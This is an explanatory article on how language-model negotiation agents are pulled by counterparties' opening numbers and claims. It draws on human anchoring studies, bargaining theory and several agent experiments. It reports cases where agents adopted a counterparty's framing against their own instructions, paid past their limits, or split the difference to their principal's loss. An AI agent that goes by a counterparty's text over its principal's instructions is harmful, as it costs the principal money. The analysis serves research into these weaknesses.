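# How language-model agents are anchored by counterparties' numbers and framing in negotiation

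## First offers, anchors and framing in a negotiation between agents

Negotiation is how two parties who want different terms settle on terms both can accept. People and firms have begun to hand some of this work to language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text, reads the other side's messages, decides what to offer and writes the response. The person or firm an agent bargains for is its principal. The other party, whether a person or another agent, is the counterparty.

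When people negotiate, the first number proposed tends to pull the final price towards it. Researchers now test whether agents respond in the same way, using terms from the research on people. The first offer is the first concrete price or package that either side proposes. An anchor is any number, including a first offer, that a negotiator sees early and that may pull later judgments and offers towards it. Strictly, anchoring is a pull larger than the information in the number justifies, though many authors use the word for any pull. Framing is the way a proposal is described, including the comparison it invites, as distinct from its terms. For example, a seller asking 500 will mention that the price is 20% below the list price of 625, but not that it is 25% above last year's price of 400.

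### How a language-model negotiator works

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegotiationArena, a platform on which two models bargain with each other. In its price game, each agent starts with a system prompt, an instruction that contains the rules, the agent's goal and what the item is worth to it. The seller has a production cost of 40 units of an invented currency. The buyer is willing to pay up to 60 and has 100 to spend. Neither agent sees the other's prompt.

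The software then calls the seller's model, which returns one block of text divided into tagged fields: its name, its resources, its goal, its reasoning, an acceptance or refusal, a message and a proposed trade. A parser removes the private fields, including the reasoning, and passes the message and the proposal to the buyer's model. That model returns its response in the same format, and the calls alternate until one side accepts or ten rounds have passed. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, used nearly the same loop, with a limit of 20 turns and the option to break off the negotiation.

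Between calls, the agent keeps only the conversation. The program feeds it back in at every turn, so the model receives the principal's instruction and everything the counterparty has written as one text. Chat models are also designed for text with fixed roles: a system prompt, then alternating user and assistant messages. Bianchi and colleagues kept this order so the games would resemble the conversations the models were trained on. As a result, the counterparty's message appears in the user role, which normally belongs to the person the model is helping.

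In a system of this design, an agent's price limit is only a line of text in the prompt, and the software doesn't enforce it. In about a fifth of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, mistook the production cost of 40 for the price at which it had to sell. When Bianchi and colleagues swapped the two valuations, so that the item was worth 60 to the seller and only 40 to the buyer, the models still bought it for more than 40. These models date from 2023, and their error rate is no guide to that of current models.

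### Limits, targets and the price between them

A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still rather deal than walk away. In the original game the seller's is 40 and the buyer's is 60. The bargaining range between them is 20 units wide, and any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal. At 45 the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 15, and at 55 those gains are swapped. The gains add up to 20 at every price in the range, so whatever a first offer adds to one side's gain is taken from the other's. A concession is a change in a party's own offer that favours the counterparty. For example, a seller who comes down from 58 to 52 has conceded 6.

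The target price is the one a party hopes to get. Takenami and colleagues scored deals on a scale that uses both target and limit. At a price p the buyer's utility is

(buyer's limit − p) / (buyer's limit − buyer's target)

which comes to 1 at the target, 0 at the limit and less than 0 beyond it. The seller's utility is the mirror image. They derived the limits from the targets by a fixed rule: the gap from the seller's target down to the buyer's limit, the gap from there to the seller's limit, and the gap from there to the buyer's target stand as 3 to 4 to 3. On that rule, limits of 40 and 60 go with targets of 75 for the seller and 25 for the buyer, and the buyer's utility is 0.43 at a price of 45 and 0.14 at 55.

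Their agents, however, saw only the targets. The study used the limits for scoring and gave the agents no figure at which to stop. A buyer that ends with negative utility has therefore done badly without breaking an instruction.

### First offers among people

Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* describes the classic demonstration of anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. The two psychologists rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The spin carried no information about the United Nations, so the whole 20-point gap is error.

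The finding has held up in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 2,601 effects. Judgments made after high and low anchors differed by 0.825 standard deviations, and the difference remained large after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Numbers that people just happened to see had a weaker effect or none. The recipient of a first offer has to compare it with a price of their own, so it is not an incidental number of this kind.

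Unlike a random number, a first offer usually comes from someone who knows something about the item, so it is sensible, up to a point, for a buyer to treat a house's list price as a sign of its value. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, ran three experiments in which a buyer and a seller negotiated face to face or by e-mail. Whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the settlement price.

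In 2006 Orr and Guthrie pooled 19 results from 16 articles, nearly all of them on live simulated negotiations, and found a correlation of 0.497 between the anchor and the outcome. Squared, that is about 0.25, so anchors account for roughly a quarter of the variation in outcomes. They also say that each extra dollar in the opening offer adds fifty cents to the final price, but this follows from the correlation only if opening offers and final prices vary by the same amount. The correlation was 0.54 where the recipient had little other information and 0.38 where the recipient knew something of the other side's costs, limit or alternatives. Among negotiators with relevant professional experience it was 0.37. The two lower figures are based on few studies, and the margins of error overlap, so information and experience probably weaken anchoring, but nobody has measured well by how much.

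*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger synthesis, covering 374 effects from 90 studies. It reports three measures separately. Negotiators who moved first did better than those who moved second by 0.42 standard deviations. First offers correlated with agreements at 0.62. In experiments that assigned the opening offer, ambitious openings beat moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations. Only the correlation stayed reliably positive under every correction for publication bias. The advantage of moving first shrank to between −0.13 and 0.32, and the advantage of ambitious openings was no longer statistically significant under one of the methods. But the correlation is the weakest evidence of cause among the three, because a seller with a better item will open high and sell high whether or not the opening influenced anyone.

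In one of their own experiments, Petrowsky and colleagues had 1,052 people online play the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant with a limit of 25 million dollars, a case they took from Galinsky and Mussweiler. A scripted seller opened at 21, 26, 31 or 36 million and rejected each counteroffer below that figure, up to the fourth. Higher openings led to higher counteroffers, and the opening accounted for about 13% of the variation in the first counteroffer and 32% in the last. This is good evidence that the opening influenced the counteroffers, but it doesn't show how much of the effect was bias and how much was buyers learning what this seller would accept.

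Buyers who received high opening offers also expected the talks to fail more often and thought worse of the relationship, and across the pooled studies ambitious opening offers led to more breakdowns. All the effects on price were smaller in negotiations over several issues than in those over price alone. According to *When your anchor sinks your boat*, when one party has perfect background information and the other has none, both do better by not making the first offer. An uninformed seller, for example, may ask for less than the buyer was ready to pay.

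Galinsky and Mussweiler reported that the opener's advantage disappeared when the recipient thought about the opener's alternatives to a deal, the opener's reservation price, or the recipient's own target. This fits one leading account of anchoring, in which a high price brings to mind facts that would justify it, so a negotiator can offset the pull by thinking of facts against it. But the samples were too small to establish that the advantage disappeared. For the groups given these instructions, Orr and Guthrie list samples of 16 to 20 and correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between first offer and price, which at that sample size are statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the usual 0.5.

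Other remedies have a poorer record in the literature that Orr and Guthrie review. Telling people about anchoring does not reduce it, nor does urging them to concentrate, and paying them for accurate answers has mostly failed. Asking negotiators to list reasons why their judgment might be wrong, a technique known as "consider the opposite", gives some protection. A principal could easily add most of these remedies to an agent's prompt, but the human results are only weak evidence of which would work there.

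### A number that pulls and a claim that passes for fact

A counterparty's opening price of 500 has influenced an agent if the agent counters with 450 when it would otherwise have offered 400. This can happen without any change in the agent's account of what the item is worth. If the counterparty instead claims that "the market rate is 500", the agent accepts this as a fact, reasons from it and may repeat it in its own messages, after which both sides treat it as common ground.

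The human literature often uses "anchoring" for both the pull of a number and the effect of the information it conveys. In one experiment that Orr and Guthrie describe, William Bottom and Paul Paese gave business students who were buying a used truck a tip that another purchaser would pay the seller $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000. The buyers paid an average of $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733, respectively. A buyer who trusts the tip is right to offer more, because a seller who can get $20,000 elsewhere has no reason to take less. These buyers lost money because they believed a false claim that they had no reason to doubt, so a remedy for the pull of numbers would not have helped them.

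A number can also frame an offer. Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie asked students to respond to a final settlement offer of 12,000 dollars over a defective car. Some had first received an offer of 2,000 dollars and others one of 10,000. The first group was more willing to accept the same final offer, because 12,000 looks more generous after an offer of 2,000 than after one of 10,000.

One game between agents in the study by Bianchi and colleagues shows the second route in its crudest form. GPT-3.5 held all the money that the two players were to divide, and it offered Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, $30 in return for $10. Claude 2.1 had no money to give, but it accepted, and in its private reasoning it described the exchange as a fair trade that benefited both sides. It had followed the counterparty's description of the situation instead of its own instructions.

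Whether a shift is a mistake depends on how much the number or claim is worth as evidence, and bargaining theory provides a formal test for this. But a principal who never reads the transcript can't tell from the result alone that any shift took place. The agent for the buyer with a limit of 60 would have settled at 45 but, after a high opening, settles at 55. The principal learns that the agent bought at 55, under the limit, but not that the shift gave half of the 20 units at stake to the seller. In one market experiment, people whose agents had struck worse deals did not notice. A seller's claim can also reach the principal through the principal's own agent. For example, an agent that has accepted the seller's figure of 500 as the market rate may report that it bought at 480, below the market rate.

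## What a counterparty's number or claim should count for

A seller may ask for a high price because the item cost a lot to make, or just to see whether the buyer will pay it. How far the buyer should move in response depends on how common each reason is among the sellers it meets. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact amount, which is the benchmark for judging whether an agent has learned from an offer or moved too far towards it.

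### The same opening price in two markets

Suppose an item is worth 60 to a buyer, who thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 50. The seller names a price, the buyer replies with one final offer, and the seller accepts any offer that covers the cost. The only sensible offers are 50 and 20. Either kind of seller would accept 50, which would leave the buyer a gain of 10. An offer of 20 would leave a gain of 40, but only a low-cost seller would accept it. At the initial odds, the low offer gains the buyer 0.5 × 40 = 20 on average, which is more than 10, so the buyer should make the low offer.

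Now the seller asks for 70. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that this seller's cost is high:

P(high cost | asks 70) = P(asks 70 | high cost) × P(high cost) / P(asks 70)

If every high-cost seller asks for 70 and every low-cost seller asks for less, the probability that a seller asking for 70 has a high cost is (1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. The buyer then knows that the cost is 50 and that an offer of 20 will fail, so it should raise its offer from 20 to 50. If all sellers ask for 70, the probability is (1 × 0.5) / 1 = 0.5, the same as before the buyer heard the opening. The buyer has learned nothing about the seller's cost and should still offer 20.

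In most markets, some but not all low-cost sellers also ask for 70. If a share q of them do, the probability that a seller who asks for 70 has a high cost is 1 / (1 + q). Offering 50 is better than offering 20 only when that probability is above three quarters, which means that fewer than a third of the low-cost sellers are bluffing.

Low-cost sellers have an incentive to bluff. If buyers respond to 70 by offering 50, a seller with a cost of 20 can also ask for 70 and make 30, and the opening soon stops being informative. Fear that the negotiation will fail can deter some of them. As de Haan and Linde (2022) point out in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, a buyer who values the item highly loses more if the negotiation fails, and so may open with a more generous offer. By the same logic, a low-cost seller may ask for less. An opening may also indicate how the seller will bargain, as well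 as its costs. A very high one is more likely to come from a seller with a good alternative or a taste for hard bargaining, and a softer reply may then be correct.

Real negotiations have more rounds and more possible costs, but researchers can sometimes still compute the benchmark. Liang and Xu (2026) did so for supply-chain contracts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

### When an unverifiable claim carries information

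Sellers also make claims, such as "my costs are 50" or "someone else has offered me 55". Economists call a claim cheap talk if making it doesn't in itself leave the speaker worse off and the listener can't check it during the negotiation. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that a rational listener shouldn't ignore all cheap talk from an interested party, because a false claim can lead the listener into a decision that is bad for both of them.

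In their example, a worker, Sally, knows her own ability, and a firm must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be bored in the easy job when she is able, and overwhelmed in the demanding job when she isn't, she will tell the truth and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody monitors performance, she wants it whatever her ability, so her claim to be able gives the firm no information. A claim is credible when the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

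A seller's claim that "my costs are 50" is not credible on its own, because a seller whose costs are 20 would also like the buyer to believe it. When the two sides' interests are completely opposed, no message can improve on silence (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT). But the parties to a negotiation are rarely opposed on everything. Both lose if a worthwhile deal fails, and in a negotiation over several issues they may want the same thing on some of them.

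*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when interests are partly aligned. For example, suppose a supplier knows how much storage a client needs, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The client wants to buy exactly what it needs, while the supplier wants it to buy 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the amount it prefers.

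The supplier can't credibly state an exact figure. If the client took figures at face value, a supplier whose client needed 0.5 would say 0.6. Farrell and Rabin explain that a fixed discount doesn't help, because if the client subtracts some amount from every figure, the supplier adds that amount first. A principal who tells an agent to take 10% off every claim will have the same problem once counterparties know about the discount.

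A vaguer statement can still be honest. Suppose the supplier says "low" when the need is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The client then buys the average of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At a need of exactly 0.3, the supplier would like the client to buy 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 0.3, exaggerating by saying "high" would move the purchase further from the amount the supplier wants, and above 0.3 saying "low" would do the same, so it never gains by lying.

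If b is how much more the supplier wants the client to buy, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2b. The line reaches zero when b is 0.25, and at that value or above, no message is informative. A third category is possible only when b is below 1/12, and even smaller values allow more categories. When interests are perfectly aligned (b = 0), the supplier can state the exact need.

A seller's comparison of its goods can be credible even when its praise for them isn't. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains equally from selling either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, although it has every reason to call both excellent. If the buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.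 An agent that ignored everything the seller wrote would lose this information.

People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" An agent can ask the same question about each claim it receives. Treating every message as noise is also always consistent with rationality, because if listeners ignore all claims, speakers have no reason to make them meaningful, which in turn justifies ignoring them. But Farrell and Rabin regard this as a poor description of people who share a language.

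Real sellers are also more honest than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk* (Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra, 2023), the seller knew its own production cost and could post a non-binding price request, the buyer made one bid, and the seller accepted or refused. Sellers with higher costs asked for more, and buyers bid more to them, although in theory the requests should have carried no information and had no effect. Among deals where the total gain available was at most 20,000 units of the experiment's currency, the share that closed was 16.6 percentage points higher when sellers could post a request. Across all deals, the share that closed barely changed (69.5% against 68.0%). Requests were less informative when two buyers competed for the item.

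A buyer who dismissed every request as uninformative would have missed some of those small deals. But the result doesn't carry over directly to negotiations between agents, because how much a buyer should discount a seller's agent's claims about its costs depends on how often the agent misstates them, which varies with its model and instructions.

If a seller says that the market rate is 500 and links to a price list that the agent can open, the claim deserves far more weight than it would without the link. In models of verifiable disclosure, a seller can withhold a document but can't forge one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such models at one end of a continuum and cheap talk at the other. If a seller could easily produce an invoice and doesn't, the buyer has some reason to think that the invoice would have shown a lower cost.

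### Three routes from a first offer to the price

A seller's opening offer can raise the final price in three ways. The buyer may learn something from it about the seller's costs or determination and rationally offer more. The buyer may also be biased by it and move further than the information justifies. Finally, the opening can raise the price without changing what the buyer believes, because many negotiators move towards each other by splitting the difference, and a higher opening raises the midpoint.

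In one example, a seller opens at 70 and a buyer replies with 30. Each later offer is the midpoint of the two sides' most recent offers, so the seller comes down to 50, the buyer goes up to 40, the seller comes down to 45, and so on. The table shows the same exchange when the seller opens at 79 and the buyer still replies with 30.

| Step | Seller opens at 70 | Seller opens at 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening | 30 | 30 |
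| Seller's second offer | 50 | 54.5 |
| Buyer's second offer | 40 | 42.3 |
| Seller's third offer | 45 | 48.4 |
| Buyer's third offer | 42.5 | 45.3 |
| Price on which they converge | 43.3 | 46.3 |

The initial gap is 40. The buyer's first concession covers a quarter of it, the next a sixteenth, and each later one a quarter of the one before. These fractions add up to a third, so the buyer ends a third of the way up from its own opening:

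price = 30 + (70 − 30) / 3 = (70 + 2 × 30) / 3 = 43.3

Raising the seller's opening by 9 raises the price by 3, even though neither side has learned anything or misjudged the item's value. The result also depends on who splits the difference first. If the buyer had moved to the midpoint first, the price would have been (2 × 70 + 30) / 3 = 56.7.

So far the buyer's opening has stayed at 30. Suppose instead that it rises by k units for every unit the seller adds to its own opening. The price then rises by (1 + 2k) / 3 for each unit the seller adds. If k is zero, a seller's opening that is 9 higher raises the price by 3, as before. If k is one half, the price rises by 6. If the buyer always opens 40 below the seller, k is 1 and the price rises by the full 9. The seller's opening has no effect on the price when k is minus one half, so a buyer can offset a 9-unit increase by lowering its own opening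 by 4.50, without knowing anything more about the seller.

Any of the three routes could produce the value of k. A buyer may open higher because it has inferred a higher cost, because it follows a habit such as offering a fixed percentage of the asking price, or because the number has biased its judgment. A strong correlation between first offers and final prices is compatible with all three.

Splitting the difference is reasonable when both parties open at similar distances from a fair price. Bianchi and colleagues saw GPT-4 do it. But the habit is easy to exploit because the formula ignores both sides' limits. Against a buyer who opens at 30, a seller who opens at 120 will get a price of 60, the most that the buyer in NegotiationArena's standard game was willing to pay. If the seller opens any higher, the rule takes this buyer past its limit unless something else stops it. An agent can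 therefore lose money for its principal just by following the rule, and correcting its beliefs about the seller would not help.

### Which way the error runs

The error in an offer is the actual offer minus the offer that a party with the same limit and correctly revised beliefs would have made. Anchoring moves offers too far towards the counterparty's number. A buyer facing a high opening therefore offers too much, which is a positive error, and a seller facing a low opening asks for too little, which is a negative error.

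Being anchored doesn't always hurt a negotiator. When an uninformed seller opens too low, a buyer drawn towards that price saves money. Petrowsky and colleagues call this mis-anchoring.

The opposite error is to discount every claim. In the market where only high-cost sellers ask for 70, a buyer who treats the request as a bluff and offers 20 loses every one of those deals, each worth 10. Where all sellers ask for 70, a buyer who believes the request and offers 50 gains 10 instead of an expected 20. In this example either mistake costs the buyer 10 on average, and whether the mistake is believing the request or dismissing it depends on the market.

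Suspicion is harder to see in the results. In the market where the opening reveals the cost, a buyer who always offers 20 pays an average of 20 per deal. A buyer who reads the opening correctly pays 20 to half of the sellers and 50 to the others, an average of 35. The suspicious buyer pays much less per deal but closes only half as many, so its average gain per negotiation is 20, against the other buyer's 25. An evaluation therefore has to count a failed negotiation as a gain of zero rather than drop it from the data. Petrowsky and colleagues note that studies of people have often excluded failed negotiations, which may have exaggerated the benefits of a strong first offer.

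### Isolating the bias

De Haan and Linde designed an experiment with people to separate the bias a number causes from the information it carries. A producer with a private cost of between 200 and 600 points made one take-it-or-leave-it price offer to a retailer, who could resell the item for between 600 and 1,100. Before choosing a price, the producer had to say whether it would be higher or lower than a given number. For some producers, a computer drew the number at random from 0 to 1,100. For others, it came from a second retailer, who shared the profit but took no part in the decision, and who only sometimes knew the resale price. For the rest, it came from the retailer who would accept or refuse the offer. A control group saw no number.

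For a producer who cares only about expected profit, the best price is 550 plus half the cost, regardless of the random number. Yet each extra point in the random number raised the price by 0.22 points. This effect is bias, because no producer could mistake the random number for evidence. Across the whole range from 0 to 1,100, it changes the price by about 240 points, more than the 200-point gap between the best prices for the lowest-cost and highest-cost producers.

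Numbers chosen by people with an interest in a low price had about the same effect, and the effect was no larger when those people knew the resale price. De Haan and Linde conclude that anchoring works even when the number comes from an opponent, and that they found no sign that the numbers worked by conveying information. The first conclusion is better supported. Only about 30 producers saw each kind of number, and the margins of error on the differences between groups are wide enough to hide an information effect as large as the anchoring effect. The higher-or-lower question also forces more attention onto the number than an ordinary opening offer would.

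The midpoint formula shows how much this can matter in a longer negotiation. If a buyer's opening offer rose by 0.22 for each one-unit increase in the seller's, and both sides then split the difference, the price would rise by 0.48. Bias in the buyer's opening would account for only 0.15 of that, and concession arithmetic for the other 0.33. The example is only an illustration and combines results from different settings, but it shows why the final price is a poor measure of bias.

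To isolate bias, an experimenter has to assign the number, because sellers with better items would otherwise choose higher numbers. The recipient must know that the number is uninformative and have the same information about how it arose, whatever the number is. The experimenter also has to keep the limits, the targets and the wording of the message the same, or an effect of framing may be mistaken for an effect of the number.

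The counterparty's later behaviour is harder to hold fixed. In the pharmaceutical-plant experiment by Petrowsky and colleagues, the scripted seller rejected counteroffers below its opening price, so a higher opening also meant a tougher seller. If the script instead keeps later offers identical, a seller who drops from 79 to 50 makes a bigger concession than one who drops from 70 to 50, and may seem more flexible. Measuring the first counteroffer avoids both problems because the seller has not yet responded, but a buyer who expects to split the difference may set that counteroffer with later rounds in mind. De Haan and Linde removed this complication by allowing only one offer.

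An experimenter can also keep the number fixed and change how informative it is. Two groups of agents would receive the same opening of 70, but the experimenter would tell one group that only high-cost sellers ask for that much and the other that all sellers do. With the costs and values of the first example, an agent that weighs the evidence correctly offers 50 in the first group and 20 in the second. An agent that offers 50 in both is treating the number as evidence even when all sellers ask for it, and one that offers 20 in both is ignoring the number even when it is evidence of a high cost.

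## Correlations between first offers and final prices in simulated negotiations

An experimenter has to set the opening price to isolate bias, but much of the early evidence on language-model agents comes from studies in which the agents chose it themselves. Researchers had two agents bargain many times, usually in self-play, with the same model on both sides, and then computed the correlation between the first offer and the final price. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that higher first offers go with higher final prices. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between the two prices fits a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only the rank of each price.

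### GPT-4 against itself

Bianchi and colleagues ran 100 price games between two copies of a late-2023 version of GPT-4. For each game, the software drew the seller's production cost from the range 20 to 40 and the buyer's willingness to pay from the range 60 to 80. The seller always moved first, and its opening price had a Spearman correlation of 0.716 with the final price. The researchers took this as a sign that the opening price was a strong anchor.

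The seller's cost could have produced this correlation without any anchoring. Suppose every seller opens at 30 above its cost, and the buyer always bargains it down to its minimum price, 15 above cost. A seller with a cost of 20 opens at 50 and sells at 35, while one with a cost of 40 opens at 70 and sells at 55. The correlation between first offers and final prices is 1, but either seller would have sold at the same price if it had opened 5 higher.

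Bianchi and colleagues also compared each counteroffer with the midpoint of the two offers before it and found a strong positive correlation. They concluded that both agents were splitting the difference, which would mean that a higher opening offer automatically raises the final price. The correlation is weaker evidence for an exact midpoint rule than it seems, because offers within one game tend to be all high or all low. An agent that moved only a quarter of the way towards the other side would also produce counteroffers that correlate with the midpoint.

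When GPT-4 played a buyer whose willingness to pay was about ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's opening offer with a higher price in 41% of games, compared with 11% when it played an ordinary buyer. A buyer gains nothing by doing this, whatever its limit. Instructing GPT-4 to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as a necessary part of negotiating, even when the seller's price was already excellent. If so, the buyers' own limit, rather than the seller's offer, pulled their bids upwards.

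Making the first offer did not help sellers much either. Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 negotiations for each pairing of four models in the standard game, where the seller values the item at 40 and the buyer values it at 60. The average price was below 50 in most pairings, so the buyer gained more than the seller. GPT-4 paid an average of 41 as a buyer, which left the seller a gain of 1. A first offer can therefore predict the final price well even when the side that made it gets a poor price.

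### Newer models and round numbers

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the 100-game experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They kept self-play and the same ranges for the private values but rescaled both prices before correlating them:

rescaled price = (price − seller's value) / (buyer's value − seller's value)

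Prices are rescaled so that 0 is the seller's cost, 1 is the buyer's limit, and 0.5 splits the gains equally. The Spearman correlation between first offer and final price was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Final prices were also close to the first offers. Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring.

The correlations of 0.716, 0.78 and 0.91 don't show that anchoring grows with each generation of models. Bianchi and colleagues describe no rescaling, so their figure measures something different from the other two. The gap between Claude and Gemini is larger than chance would easily produce in 100 games each, but it could have several causes besides a difference in how strongly the buyers were anchored.

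Ríos and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Their main runs used 0.7. Gemini's correlation hardly changed, from 0.90 at a temperature of 0 to 0.92 at 1. Claude's rose from 0.71 to 0.90, which they call counterintuitive, since more randomness should weaken the link between the two prices. The higher temperature may have made the seller's first offers more varied, which can raise the correlation even if buyers respond to any given offer as before.

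At the main setting, sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40, but their first offers clustered on a few round numbers, mostly 50 and other multiples of five. Ríos and colleagues call this "semantic anchoring". It differs from anchoring by a counterparty because the seller makes its first offer before seeing any number from the buyer. It can still cost the seller money. Every buyer in these games would have paid at least 60, so a seller that opened at 50 gave up at least 10 before the buyer replied, although it had no way of knowing this.

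A bias toward round numbers may also explain an odd result in the earlier study. When Bianchi and colleagues multiplied the cost, the buyer's limit and the buyer's money by the same factor, the item sold for a smaller share of the buyer's money as the amounts grew, even though that share should have stayed the same. If agents favour particular numbers, a correlation measured on prices between 20 and 80 may not hold for a contract worth 40,000.

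### Who gains as the range widens

Ríos and colleagues then varied the width of the bargaining range from 10 to 90, with 20 self-play games at each width. The seller gained more than the buyer when the range was narrow and less when it was wide. The two sides gained equally at a width of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues suggest that Gemini values the item more when selling and so holds out longer.

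Claude's crossover may have a simpler explanation. If the range widens because the buyer's limit rises while the seller's cost stays at 40, the seller can't see the change and has no reason to open higher. If the price then stays at 65, the seller always gains 25 and the buyer gains the rest of the range. The buyer would gain less than the seller when the range is narrower than 50 and more when it is wider, which matches Claude's crossover.

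A constant price can't fully explain why the advantage passes from seller to buyer, because 65 would exceed the buyer's limit in the narrowest ranges. But the price only has to rise more slowly than the midpoint of the range for this shift to occur. Ríos and colleagues don't report how they set the two values, so the crossover may depend on which value they moved as well as on the model.

The models' results also differed widely when they played one another. In games with values of 40 and 60, six models each played 120 times in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, earned little as either.

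### How rescaling can create a correlation

Dividing two prices by the same number can make them correlate even if they are unrelated. The rescaling formula applies the seller's and buyer's values, which change from game to game, to both the first offer and the final price. To see how much this could matter, suppose the first offer is always 50 and the final price is always 45, whatever the private values.

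| Seller's value | Buyer's value | First offer | Final price | Rescaled first offer | Rescaled final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 40 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The raw prices never vary, so their correlation is undefined. The rescaled prices have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Both prices sit higher within the range when either the seller's or the buyer's value is low, so the two rescaled prices rise and fall together. The best-fitting line through the four points has a slope of 1, parallel to the diagonal that Ríos and colleagues drew.

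The pattern extends beyond the four pairs. If the seller's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40 and the buyer's anywhere from 60 to 80, as in the experiment, constant prices of 50 and 45 give a Pearson correlation of about 0.96, which is higher than either model's. A constant first offer is also a plausible assumption, since many of the real openings were 50.

None of this refutes the finding. The real final prices varied, and if the openings did influence them, that would also make the rescaled correlation high. Ríos and colleagues had a good reason to rescale, since raw prices can correlate just because sellers with high costs ask for more and get more. But rescaling doesn't reliably fix this. If a seller always opens 30 above its cost and settles for 15 above it, its rescaled prices are 30 and 15 divided by the width of the range, so they correlate perfectly too as the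 width varies.

An analyst could check how much of the correlation comes from the formula by shuffling the raw final prices among the 100 games, so that each first offer is paired with a price from another game. Both numbers would then be rescaled with the values of the first offer's game. Any correlation left after shuffling can't come from a link between a first offer and its own final price. If the shuffled data gave a correlation of 0.5 and the real data gave 0.91, for example, anchoring might still explain the difference.

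Ríos and colleagues also have data without this problem, from their games with values of 40 and 60. The formula is the same in all of these games, so it can't create or change a correlation. They ran 20 games for each of 36 pairings of six models, or 720 games in total. Twenty games is a small sample for a correlation within one pairing, but an analyst could average the results across all the pairings.

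### Supply-chain contracts

Liang and Xu correlated raw offers with raw outcomes, so their figures don't depend on rescaling. In their negotiations, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40), while the seller knows only that each is equally likely. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to each side at a rate both know.

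Nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, played both sides of this game. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The buyer opened in 1,080 negotiations and the seller in another 1,080. The table gives the Pearson correlations between opening and final terms.

| Who opens | Buyers included | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High demand | 0.349 | 0.687 |
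| Buyer | Low demand | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | All | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High demand | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low demand | 0.269 | 0.478 |

When the buyer opens, the correlation between opening and final quantity is 0.911 overall but only about a third within each buyer type, high-demand or low-demand. High-demand buyers opened at 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers at 41.6, and both ended near where they began. Most of the overall correlation therefore arises because buyers with more customers both request and buy more units.

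When the seller opens, combining the two buyer types instead lowers the correlation to 0.164, below the figure for either type alone. The seller doesn't know the buyer's demand, and its first offer averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between 40 and 80. High-demand buyers then negotiated the quantity up and low-demand buyers negotiated it down, so similar first offers led to different final quantities.

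Liang and Xu conclude that sellers' opening offers are weaker anchors than buyers'. The overall figures and those for low-demand buyers support this. But for high-demand buyers, both correlations are slightly higher when the seller opens (0.435 against 0.349 for quantity, and 0.725 against 0.687 for payment).

Liang and Xu decided who would open, so the average quantities are more informative than any of these correlations. High-demand buyers ended with 74.4 units when the seller opened at about 60 and 74.3 when the buyers opened at about 78. Low-demand buyers ended with 40.0 units when the seller opened at about 60 and 41.9 when the buyers opened at about 42. An average difference of 17 to 19 units in the opening changed the final quantity by less than 2 units.

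That is good evidence against a lasting effect on quantity, but quantity is the easier term to get right. Both sides are better off when the buyer orders the amount that suits its demand, and the prompts contained everything needed to calculate it. Their interests conflict over the payment, where the correlations within each type were higher, between 0.48 and 0.73.

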